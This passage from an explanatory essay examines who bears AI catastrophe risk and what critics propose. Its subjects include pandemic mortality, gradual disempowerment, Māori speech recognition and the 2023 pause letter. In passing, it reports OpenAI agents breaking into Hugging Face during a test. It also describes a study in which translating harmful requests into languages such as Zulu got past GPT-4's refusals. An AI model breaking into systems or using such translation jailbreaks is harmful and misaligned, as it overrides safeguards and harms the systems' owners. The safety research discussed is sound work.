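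Neither comparison adjusts for age, although COVID-19 mostly killed old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries. Msemburi and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing Germany and Iran, which each have about 83 million people. Germany normally has almost 2.5 times as many deaths a year as Iran because its population is older. If each country had an extra 100,000 deaths, their excess death rates per head would be the same, but the increase over normal mortality would be far larger in Iran. So when a rich country and a poor one have equal death rates, people of the same age have probably not been equally safe in both.

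The low figure for the poorest countries is the least reliable. Only 6 of the 47 countries in the World Health Organization's African region had monthly national death records for the period. *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in low-and lower-middle-income countries* found 24 usable studies, only five of them from low-income countries. One of those five estimated deaths in Yemen by counting new graves, and another covered only newborns admitted to a unit in Uganda.

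Income explains only part of the pattern. According to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, central and eastern Europe and central Asia had the highest excess death rate of any large region, at 270 per 100,000, compared with 90 in high-income countries and 24 in a region covering east and southeast Asia and Oceania. Bulgaria had the highest national rate, although it had access to the European Union's vaccine supply. Men, the sex with more social power, accounted for 57% of excess deaths worldwide.

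Access to COVID-19 vaccines was much more unequal. By the end of 2021, about three in four people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Msemburi and colleagues report that infections outpaced vaccination that year in many populous places where the virus had previously spread little. Global excess deaths rose from 4.5 million in 2020 to 10.4 million in 2021. If someone developed a defence against an AI-designed virus or a new kind of cyberattack, rich countries would probably get it first again.

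### Earthquakes and nuclear winter

The difference is clearer in sudden disasters. In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later one of magnitude 8.8, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed about 500 in Chile. Haiti's earthquake struck closer to a large city, but Chile was also much richer and had enforced strict building codes for decades. The World Meteorological Organization found that 91% of deaths from weather, climate and water disasters between 1970 and 2019 were in developing countries. Since most people live in those countries, the death rate there was perhaps two or three times the rate in rich countries.

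Nuclear war is closer in scale to the catastrophe that safety researchers fear. *Extinction of the human species* cites a model by Xia and colleagues in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. More than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects much less soot and so a milder famine.

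These totals don't show how deaths would divide between rich and poor. Cooling would damage farms in Russia, Europe and North America more than farms near the equator, so some of the worst crop failures would be in rich countries. But those countries also export much of the world's grain. If they stopped exporting it, people in importing countries could starve even where the local climate had hardly changed. Purchasing power, farmland and latitude would all matter, and they don't always favour the same countries.

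### Whose jobs AI could change

The closest thing to direct evidence on AI is about jobs. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated the share of the world's jobs that involve tasks generative AI could do. Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs* reports that this share was 34% in rich countries and 11% in low-income ones, the opposite of what the argument from vulnerability would suggest. Office work is the most exposed, and poor countries have less of it.

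In high-income countries, the jobs at the highest risk of automation make up 9.6% of women's employment and about 3.5% of men's, according to ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI*. That headline overstates the finding, because the International Labour Organization expects AI to change most of these jobs without eliminating them. Worldwide, only 3.3% of workers are in the most exposed category, Párraga Pérez (2025) reports in *Generative AI and Jobs*. She adds that the researchers used Polish data on what workers do, which may describe a clerk's work in Nairobi less well than in Warsaw.

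Poorer countries could still lose more even if they are less exposed to AI. A clerk who loses her job in Germany can claim unemployment benefit, while one in the Philippines may have only her family to support her. Abungu and colleagues also expect Western companies to bring home and automate work they once sent abroad. A country could then lose export income it needs to buy fuel and medicine, even if most of its workers never use AI.

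Disadvantaged people generally feel more threatened by AI. University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries in spring 2025. In Britain, 58% of people who called themselves working class saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 32% of those who considered themselves middle or upper class. The gap between women (41%) and men (34%) was smaller. People who didn't use generative AI were more than twice as likely to feel threatened as those who did. Familiarity with AI may reduce fear of it, but people whose jobs it already helps are also more likely to use it.

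In a separate King's College London survey, described in Desmarais's *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, two-thirds of respondents other than employers thought AI's gains would go mainly to wealthy investors and corporations. Only 7% of the general public expected a fair distribution. These figures measure worry about work and money, so they are weak evidence about who would die in a catastrophe.

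### When extinction is part of the risk

How unequal the danger is overall depends on how much of it is extinction. Suppose that a survivable AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would kill 2% of rich people and 10% of poor people. Extinction is a separate possibility, and the two can't both happen. A person's chance of dying is then

(chance of survivable catastrophe × share of their group killed) + chance of extinction.

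If the probability of extinction is 1%, the total risk is 1.1% (0.1% + 1%) for a rich person and 1.5% (0.5% + 1%) for a poor one.

| Chance of extinction | Risk to a rich person | Risk to a poor person | Poor person's risk as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 1.04 |

The relative inequality almost disappears as extinction makes up a larger share of the risk. But the poor are no better off, because extinction adds the same risk for everyone and the absolute gap stays at 0.4 percentage points.

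The example also shows when rich and poor people should want different things. Suppose a government can afford to halve either the chance of extinction or the death rates in the survivable catastrophe. Someone who cares only about her own survival should choose whichever contributes more to her risk of death. The survivable catastrophe contributes 0.1 percentage points for a rich person and 0.5 for a poor one. If extinction has a probability of 0.3%, the rich person should therefore want to reduce extinction risk and the poor person should want protection from the survivable catastrophe, even though they agree on every fact and both are rational.

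This supports the critics' claim that social position can shape priorities, but only within limits. Both people should put extinction first above 0.5%, and neither should below 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and a larger gap in death rates would widen the range in which they disagree.

### From many harms to one collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a way to connect present harms to existential risk. In the usual scenario, which she calls decisive, a sudden event such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources causes an existential catastrophe. In her accumulative alternative, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. On this view, someone who fights deepfakes or mass surveillance would also be reducing existential risk. Singh and Vale had similarly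 suggested that socially and culturally mediated harms could add up to an existential one.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated news has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is routine. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation keeps them from cooperating to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

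Kasirzadeh calls this a thought experiment. Several of its parts have precedents. Automated trading has amplified market crashes, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. But evidence for each step is weaker evidence for the whole chain. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chain has about a 3% chance of being completed. At 90% per step, the chance is about 59%. Kasirzadeh does not estimate these probabilities, and she leaves it to later research to model the feedback and check the models against history.

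The last step, that the damage would be permanent, is the most doubtful, because people rebuilt after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. That explains how a crisis spreads, but not why its damage would be permanent. Countries recovered from the worst of the pandemic, partly because vaccines and money moved through the same connections.

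*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes recovery an explicit part of the calculation. For existential risk that arises through a catastrophe, it gives

probability of existential catastrophe = p × (1 − Q),

where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q can be read as the chance of avoiding a permanent loss afterwards. If p is 6% and Q is five in six, the result is 1%. If Q is 99.8%, it is about 0.01%. These are roughly the two extinction probabilities that gave such different results for rich and poor, so the dispute about unequal risk is partly a dispute about whether survivors could rebuild.

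Without an argument for a low Q, the accumulative hypothesis describes a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading, which may suit the critics better because inequalities in hospitals and savings would matter most in a slow build-up of harm followed by a partial collapse.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does more to explain why a loss might be permanent. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and workers spend much of their pay on things other people make. If AI does the work more cheaply, households lose income and companies have less reason to produce what those households want. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less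 reason to listen to voters. Companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the obvious remedies.

People could be disempowered without any machine seizing power. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but lose control over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs, which could lead to human extinction.

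Some people have already lived without the protection that comes from being needed, although Kulveit and colleagues write that this protection is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence". The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers in Australia and North America wanted land more than Indigenous labour, and that they tended to remove the people living on it. This precedent makes it more believable that people lose protection when they aren't needed. It also suggests that people whose work and votes already count for little would lose their influence first. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, describe a similar worst case for the Global South, in which whole populations become irrelevant to the world economy. They also describe a best case, in which AI gives everyone the same access to knowledge and essential services.

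In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that people would fight back. He criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He cites the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely.

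Jedlička shows that the chain has gaps, but resistance might still fail to break it, as the Luddites' did. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change, so resistance would have to come early. Even now, a call-centre worker in Manila has little leverage over a client in Chicago who can automate her job. Violent conflict over AI could also cause the catastrophe described in both scenarios.

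*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that runs from more capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. The flowchart is based on a gradual disempowerment scenario, so it clarifies the argument but is not independent evidence for it. The economic pressure to replace workers is easy to document, but it remains an assumption that this pressure would overcome every attempt to redistribute income or protect voting rights.

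### Where past disasters may mislead

Every recorded disaster left survivors to record it, so history can't show how often a species fails to recover. COVID-19 killed about 0.13% of the world's population in its worst year, and the 1918 influenza about 1%, far less than the AI catastrophe the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about, which kills more than 10%. After an ordinary disaster, help comes from places that escaped. If the damage were worldwide, rich countries might keep their supplies for themselves, which would make the outcome more unequal than any earlier disaster, or they might be too badly damaged to protect even their own people.

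AI could also change who is exposed. A family that grows its own food and draws water from a well might barely notice a week without electronic payments or mains power, while a hospital in Michigan could run out of fuel for its generators. But many Kenyans pay for almost everything by mobile phone, and farmers far from any data centre depend on imported fertiliser. An engineered virus would probably do the most harm where health care is poor, as earlier epidemics often have. An attack on software could first hurt the countries that had automated the most, then reach the poor through lost wages and missing imports.

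## What the critics propose instead

Most of the people least protected from an AI catastrophe have no part in building the systems that could cause one. The critics want to change that, some by having different people build AI and others by having different people decide what counts as safe. Several of their ideas have led to working software.

### Reform from inside the laboratory

The best-known research agenda came partly from the AI industry. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford, proposed three tactics for AI researchers. The first, "critical technical practice", means questioning the assumptions and the balance of power behind a system while building it, instead of leaving this to an ethics review at the end. The second, "reverse tutelage", means that people at the centre learn from people at the margins. In one of the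 paper's examples, people affected by a program that rated comments for toxicity exposed its limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later releases. The third is to support groups such as the Deep Learning Indaba, which brings together African machine-learning researchers, so that communities can contest AI systems and have them withdrawn.

Mohamed and colleagues call autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI critical issues, but they criticise the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, for concentrating on them without recognising that such dangers reach conflict zones in developing countries first. They also discuss the specification problem, the gap between what designers want a system to do and what it actually does, and ask whose wishes the specification should express.

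One of their cases closely resembles a standard safety problem. American health systems chose patients for extra care with an algorithm that used past treatment costs as a proxy for need, so it turned away Black patients in need more often than white ones. Safety researchers also worry about systems that pursue a poor proxy for the real goal. In this case, people could replace the proxy once they noticed it. "Decolonial AI" has less to offer if a system resists correction, because engineers can know whose values to give a machine without knowing how to make it keep them.

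A laboratory can adopt these tactics without anyone else's agreement, but it can drop them just as easily.

### Indigenous protocols

In 2019, 35 people, most of them Indigenous, from Australia, New Zealand, North America and the Pacific accepted invitations to workshops in Hawaii on the future of AI. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), by the working group of the same name, collects the results, which range from essays and poetry to software. The contributors say that there is no single Indigenous perspective and that none of them speaks for a community, but they agreed on seven guidelines. Under these, developers should work with particular communities, answer to those communities first, let them control their own data, and follow a "do-no-harm" rule from mining the minerals to disposing of the hardware. Applied strictly, that rule would stop most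 of the industry, since mining nearly always harms people or the environment.

Another set of rules, the CARE principles, covers only data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019, and the letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The earlier FAIR principles are meant to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but they don't settle who may decide to share it. Under CARE, a company that wanted recordings of a language would need agreement from the people whose language it is, as well as from each speaker recorded. Companies that collect data from the public internet would have to change their methods completely, and the principles alone can't compel them to.

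The working group also asks whether people could treat AI systems as kin, as many Indigenous traditions treat animals, rocks and wind. It fears that people who treat AI purely as a tool will become slave masters. Kinship is an attractive alternative to stories in which humans and machines must fight for supremacy, but it creates duties on both sides. A powerful machine would have to be disposed to honour its duties, and neither the group's guidelines nor Hinton's proposal for maternal machines explains how to build one that is.

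During the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team spent five days on a prototype of Hua Kiʻi, an app meant to recognise objects and name them in Hawaiian. One of the team's engineers, Michael Running Wolf, wrote a story about where such an app might lead. In the story, Hawaii is sovereign and every visitor must use an AI guide. The state penalises people for speaking other languages in most public places, and uses social credit scores to encourage respect for local culture. Indigenous control would change who holds the power that AI gives, but it wouldn't by itself prevent abuse of that power.

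The workshops led to Abundant Intelligences, a research programme run from Concordia University in Montreal with about C$23 million of Canadian public money over six years. Its researchers are trying to develop AI from Indigenous knowledge systems rather than add Indigenous data to existing designs. The programme is more ambitious than a list of guidelines, and a funder can support it without any company's consent.

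### Māori speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand, has gone furthest in putting such principles into practice. It belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. Since the 1990s it has recorded elders who grew up speaking Māori, a language that governments spent decades trying to replace with English. About 71,000 people now speak it very well. Te Hiku wanted to transcribe its archive so that more people could use it, but transcribing it by hand would have taken years.

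In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues describe how the station built its own speech recogniser. A crowd-sourcing campaign in the community produced nearly 400 hours of labelled speech for the first version. Language experts then began transcribing the archive, and a senior expert reviewed each transcript. When a recording was hard to make out, the transcriber and reviewer discussed it until they agreed. The later model has about 120 million parameters, the numbers a system learns in training, compared with 1,550 million in OpenAI's multilingual Whisper.

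The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that people who contribute recordings to Te Hiku keep ownership of them, and that Te Hiku trains its models only on material given with full consent. Te Hiku releases its tools under a *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, licence that prohibits discrimination and surveillance. Users of its programming interface may not use it to build their own collections of Māori language data. An open-source licence would allow all of these uses, including by companies that could sell the language back to its speakers.

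Engineers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate:

(words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku reduced this error rate from 27% to 10%, or from about 270 errors to about 100 in a thousand-word interview, while its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. The 5,000 hours must include more than the archive, which The Spinoff puts at around 1,000 hours of Māori speakers. The team has also added English and artificial mixtures of the two languages.

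The error rate counts every mistake equally, which caused trouble when the team tried to fix the model's tendency to lose text whenever a second person began to speak. A new version did this less often and made fewer errors overall, but it lost the earlier versions' ability to handle the local accent. Many native speakers in the north pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *whakarongo* (to listen) as "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. The new version turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

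Te Hiku's language specialists would not let the new version of the model go into use. The team suspected that the 930 hours of added English had caused the problem, because in English the sound "h" nearly always goes with the letter. It added about 90 hours of Māori with wide regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. This solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. The specialists accepted another new fault, in which the model confused two words that mark tense, because either word made a grammatical sentence.

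Someone looking only at the error rate would have released the faulty version, which would have misrecognized the speech of the five tribes' own native speakers. Some of the specialists' knowledge came from belonging to the community, the kind of advantage standpoint theorists describe. The specialists also had the authority to act on what they knew.

Outsiders' standards can be a poor guide for the same reason. Duncan and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test of speech recognition. It appeared to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language badly. A translator had rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" with a word for physical or emotional heaviness. Te Hiku made its own test, which includes four native speakers born before 1930. This is a more sensible measure of what the community wants, but Te Hiku is then judging its own work by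 a test it designed.

In May 2026, *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* gave the system's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* had given the same figure for Māori in October 2024. The figure for mixed speech matters because Māori speakers often switch between the languages. Te Hiku now wants to help smaller Indigenous communities create their own tools through a project called Papa Reo, as The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* explains. The New Zealand government awarded Papa Reo $13 million in 2019, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo' To Support The Correct Pronunciation*. The money was for seven years from 2020, so the project will soon need another source of funding.

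Te Hiku's independence has other limits. It controls the data but not the software and chips it used to build the models, which came from the American company NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Its licence also binds only people who use its tools, so Te Hiku could object to OpenAI training Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet but had no way to prevent it.

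Māori also disagree about how to protect the language. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) complains that discussions of data sovereignty have relied on Eurocentric ideas of Māori society and ignored traditional models of ownership. He proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. Keegan, a researcher at a New Zealand university, has decided not to release a synthetic Māori voice publicly and is discussing with three iwi how they might become its guardians. Both approaches require someone to decide who speaks for a community, which a licence alone cannot settle.

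### Feminist tools, and a refusal

Feminist groups have also built AI for specific purposes. In Argentina, the organisation DataGénero developed AymurAI, a program that helps a criminal court in Buenos Aires extract information about gender-based violence from its rulings. Court staff check the results before publishing anonymised data. AymurAI belongs to an international feminist research network that has also supported SafeHer, a project on women's safety on public transport in the Philippines. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists HerSafeSpace in Nigeria, Zuzi in South Africa and Ame in Botswana, all women-led projects that support survivors of violence. A court or charity can adopt such a tool without waiting for an international agreement. Showing that the tool makes women safer would require comparing places with and without it.

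Other feminists think some systems should not exist. Joana Varon and Paz Peña, who run the project Not My AI, object to a program that the Argentine province of Salta developed with Microsoft to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Its makers claimed high accuracy, but Argentine computer scientists found that the makers had tested it on data almost identical to its training data. Better data could correct that, but it would not answer Varon and Peña's complaint, because they think the program treated poor girls as the problem and put them under surveillance.

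### A broader meaning of safety

One of the most influential governance proposals came from the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had recently led the White House's science office. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they observed that AI companies claimed to be investing heavily in safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit both current and potential dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying the risks of an AI system as part of the larger systems of people and institutions around it.

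After the break-in at Hugging Face, the outside investigators studied only the agents. A sociotechnical investigation would also cover who had approved the test, what deadlines they faced, and why OpenAI took days to notice the attack. The answers would matter to anyone who fears losing control of AI, because the same managers may oversee the next agents, which may be more capable. Companies would have to let outsiders examine their internal decisions, which is a lot to ask.

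In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a meeting of AI safety and AI ethics researchers, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the meeting, noted afterwards that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, though it was unsure what role they should have. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which builds on Lazar and Nelson's article, finds that the two groups of researchers have a history of conflict but want many of the same outcomes.

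People have attacked the broader definition for opposite reasons. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana calls it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to put human extinction in the same category as the lack of variety in computer-generated pictures of mechanics. He is right that a single label can hide how little an organisation spends on one of the two, but the organisation could keep the label and report the spending separately. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, responds in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* to Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, who had just defined AI safety to include threats to vulnerable people as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen was uneasy that even this definition tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". A system can be safe, in the sense of working as intended, when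 the intention is the problem, as with the program in Salta.

### An African agenda

"Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety" has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions. They keep existential risks within their definition of the field and object that Africans have had little influence on how others govern it. Of 41 African countries assessed, 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and Kenya alone had government frameworks, government action and work by other organisations. The agenda has five parts:

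- policy based on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The forum could also bargain collectively with technology companies, which is perhaps the most useful of these ideas. A company can ignore a safety demand from one small country more easily than the same demand from 55 states that together make up a large future market. Collective bargaining would require the governments to want the same thing. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines African governments' speeches, press releases and AI strategies and concludes that these governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its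 safety. The agenda's proponents may therefore have as much persuading to do with African governments as with technology companies.

Their treatment of catastrophe is thin. A section whose heading mentions "loss of control" is mainly about armed drones, mercenaries, and militants who might hijack military AI or use chatbots for propaganda. These are serious dangers in the Sahel, but they all involve people misusing machines that still do what their users want. The proposed institute comes closer to addressing loss of control, because it would test the most advanced models. It would need access to those models and a great deal of computing power, and Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. New data centres could supply the computing power, but they also need water, which the authors acknowledge is scarce in several of the countries that might host them.

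Testing in more languages would help people outside Africa too. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach gave GPT-4 a set of harmful requests in English, and it refused nearly all of them. When they translated the requests into several languages with little training data, including Zulu, at least one translation worked for 79% of the requests. A user in London could have exploited the same weakness with a free translation program.

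### What happened in Delhi

In February 2026 India became the first country in the Global South to host one of the international AI summits that began in Britain. India organised the AI Impact Summit around access to AI, jobs and development, and safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that called for wider access to AI's benefits and proposed platforms for sharing tools and knowledge. Leading AI companies separately promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing across languages and cultures.

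The promise on languages met a demand that African researchers and Te Hiku had both made. Otherwise, the summit gave developing countries' priorities more prominence but gave their governments no power over the companies. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government rejected global governance of AI. The declaration doesn't require companies to compensate data workers or to delay models that their own staff can't control.

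Developing countries have sometimes had more effect by refusing to sign. Mohamed and colleagues recall that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because it didn't represent their interests. As host in Delhi, India wanted as many signatures as possible, which usually means asking signatories to commit to little.

### Would any of this restrain the most powerful systems?

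Most of the proposals have little to do with loss of control, and they need agreement from very different people. The table includes Gebru and Torres's recommendation that developers stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | What it does about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics in "Decolonial AI" | Researchers and their managers | Takes it seriously and asks whose goals a system should have |
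| Indigenous guidelines and CARE | Developers and the communities whose data they want | Leaves it aside |
| Te Hiku's tools and licence | The five tribes and their funders | Leaves it aside |
| Feminist tools | The courts, charities and funders involved | Leaves it aside |
| Sociotechnical safety | Companies, funders and government institutes | Addresses it by examining the organisations that run AI |
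| African agenda | African governments, donors, and companies that grant access | Lists it and would test advanced models |
| Only systems for defined tasks | Every developer of general-purpose AI, or governments able to compel them | Would remove much of the danger, though Gebru calls it overblown |

The proposals that are easiest to carry out do the least about the most powerful systems. Te Hiku could spend another ten years improving its speech recogniser without affecting what OpenAI trains. Community projects like this are still valuable, but they can't replace regulation of the largest companies. The recommendation that would restrain those companies most comes from critics who doubt that AI threatens extinction, but a reader who fears extinction could support it because of that restraint.

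Proposals for consultation have a different weakness. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which a company asks people for their views to make a project look fair and then does what it had already planned. One simple test is whether the people consulted can stop anything. Te Hiku's language specialists had that power and used it. Reviewers of international reports and delegates to summits can't stop a model's release. The same test applies to the outside evaluators whom safety advocates want to place inside AI companies.

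A veto is harder to arrange when a system affects everyone. Five tribes can decide about a tool for their own language, but a model with hundreds of millions of users has no comparable community to make that decision. If every group could block the model, in practice nobody could release it, an outcome that would satisfy some critics.

The critics disagree about what to do instead. The Indigenous working group wants its communities to take part in building AI now, because "the alternative is to have our worlds designed for us". The African agenda calls for more computing power and more local AI that is safe for African users. The Feminist Data Manifest-No, which a group of feminist scholars published in 2019, starts from practices that its signatories refuse. People can combine building with refusal, as Te Hiku does when it builds its own models and denies others the use of its data. But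 a government must either approve a proposed data centre or reject it, and the critics would not all give it the same advice.

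## Corporate power as common ground

Critics who disagree about whether to build AI or refuse it still tend to name the same opponents, the few companies that train the largest models. Many people who fear human extinction from AI name those companies too. Since 2023 both groups have put their demands in writing, in open letters, campaigns and arguments over legislation, so readers can compare what each wants done about the companies.

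### The pause letter and its reply

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this was not a ban on AI research or on products already in use. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. The research it cited included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google.

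Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on the paper rejected the letter within days. In a reply that the DAIR Institute (2023) published on 31 March, they objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype", but said they agreed with several of its recommendations and had made some of them first.

| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same |
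| Openness | Outside experts audit developers' safety rules | Companies disclose training data and model designs |
| Harm | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products produce |
| Regulation | New agencies, which also track large stocks of computing power | Rules that enforce transparency and stop exploitative labour practices |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not those leaders, nor academics who depend on industry money; the people most affected should have a say |
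| Further training | A pause of at least six months | No pause requested |

A legislature could have put the first four rows into one law without contradicting either side. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors overstated their case when they said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It mentioned propaganda and job losses, and the liability it proposed would cover harms of any kind. But its signatories asked for nothing on behalf of the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies copy. They also wanted institutions to help society cope with the disruption AI "will cause", as if it were inevitable. Gebru and her co-authors replied that the race resulted from decisions made for profit, and that people could change its direction as well as its speed.

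Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, which would have made the pause hard to enforce. She also thought the letter served the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

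Umbau's feminist essay *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* also criticises the signatories for writing as though they were the first to see how serious the danger was, and for putting the women who had been criticising the industry for years in a footnote. The essay borrows Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and inflates a company's claims about its product. The complaint about credit is fair, but it has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea. The companies ignored the request for a pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes.

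### Three accounts of the companies

Karen Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and wrote the first journalistic profile of the company. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), she compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour and told the people they conquered that this was progress. In a passage reproduced by the Whiting Foundation, she adds that empires justified their expansion by the need to compete with other empires. OpenAI now similarly argues that it should install its systems abroad before China does.

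In the Democracy Now! interview *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao gives examples of how little say the public has. Meta negotiated for a data centre in New Mexico through a shell company, Greater Kudu LLC, and residents learned who was behind it only after the deal had closed. In Memphis, about 35 unlicensed gas turbines powered Musk's supercomputer in a community that already had bad air. The reviewer for Australian Book Review, who had spent 17 years in another division of one of the companies Hao describes, found her detailed account of data work persuasive and troubling.

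Hao divides believers in general AI into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect extinction. In her view, both conclude that they must control the technology themselves. This describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic well, but not campaigners such as PauseAI, who fear extinction and want nobody to build general AI.

Bender and Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, and that predictions of paradise and of doom both help sell software that works less well than its makers claim. They advise readers to ask what a product automates and who benefits, to ridicule inflated claims, and to support workers who organise against bad automation. This advice is sound whatever one thinks of superintelligence. Their low estimate of what the software can do has been harder to defend since hundreds of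 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although a company can still exaggerate the usefulness of a dangerous product.

Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms. They take long-term risks seriously, including those from very powerful models, but object to letting superintelligence dominate the debate. They also explain why companies might welcome that focus. Profits are safe if a superintelligence stays under control, and they no longer matter if it doesn't, because everyone is dead. Worrying about superintelligence therefore costs investors nothing today, whereas a rule on discrimination or water use would cost them money.

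The argument holds against a company that funds research on superintelligence and changes nothing else, but not against anyone who asks for a moratorium, which would cost investors a great deal. Governments have also begun to restrict AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

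Müller and Spielkamp also trace influence through staffing. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. The placement shows access, but to show influence, Müller and Spielkamp would need to identify something Heinrich did that he would not have done without it.

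### Does the warning protect the incumbents?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru and Seymour, among others, suspect that warnings of extinction help AI companies do this and also advertise their products. A frightened legislature might require licences and tests that only the richest companies can afford, and consult those companies about the details.

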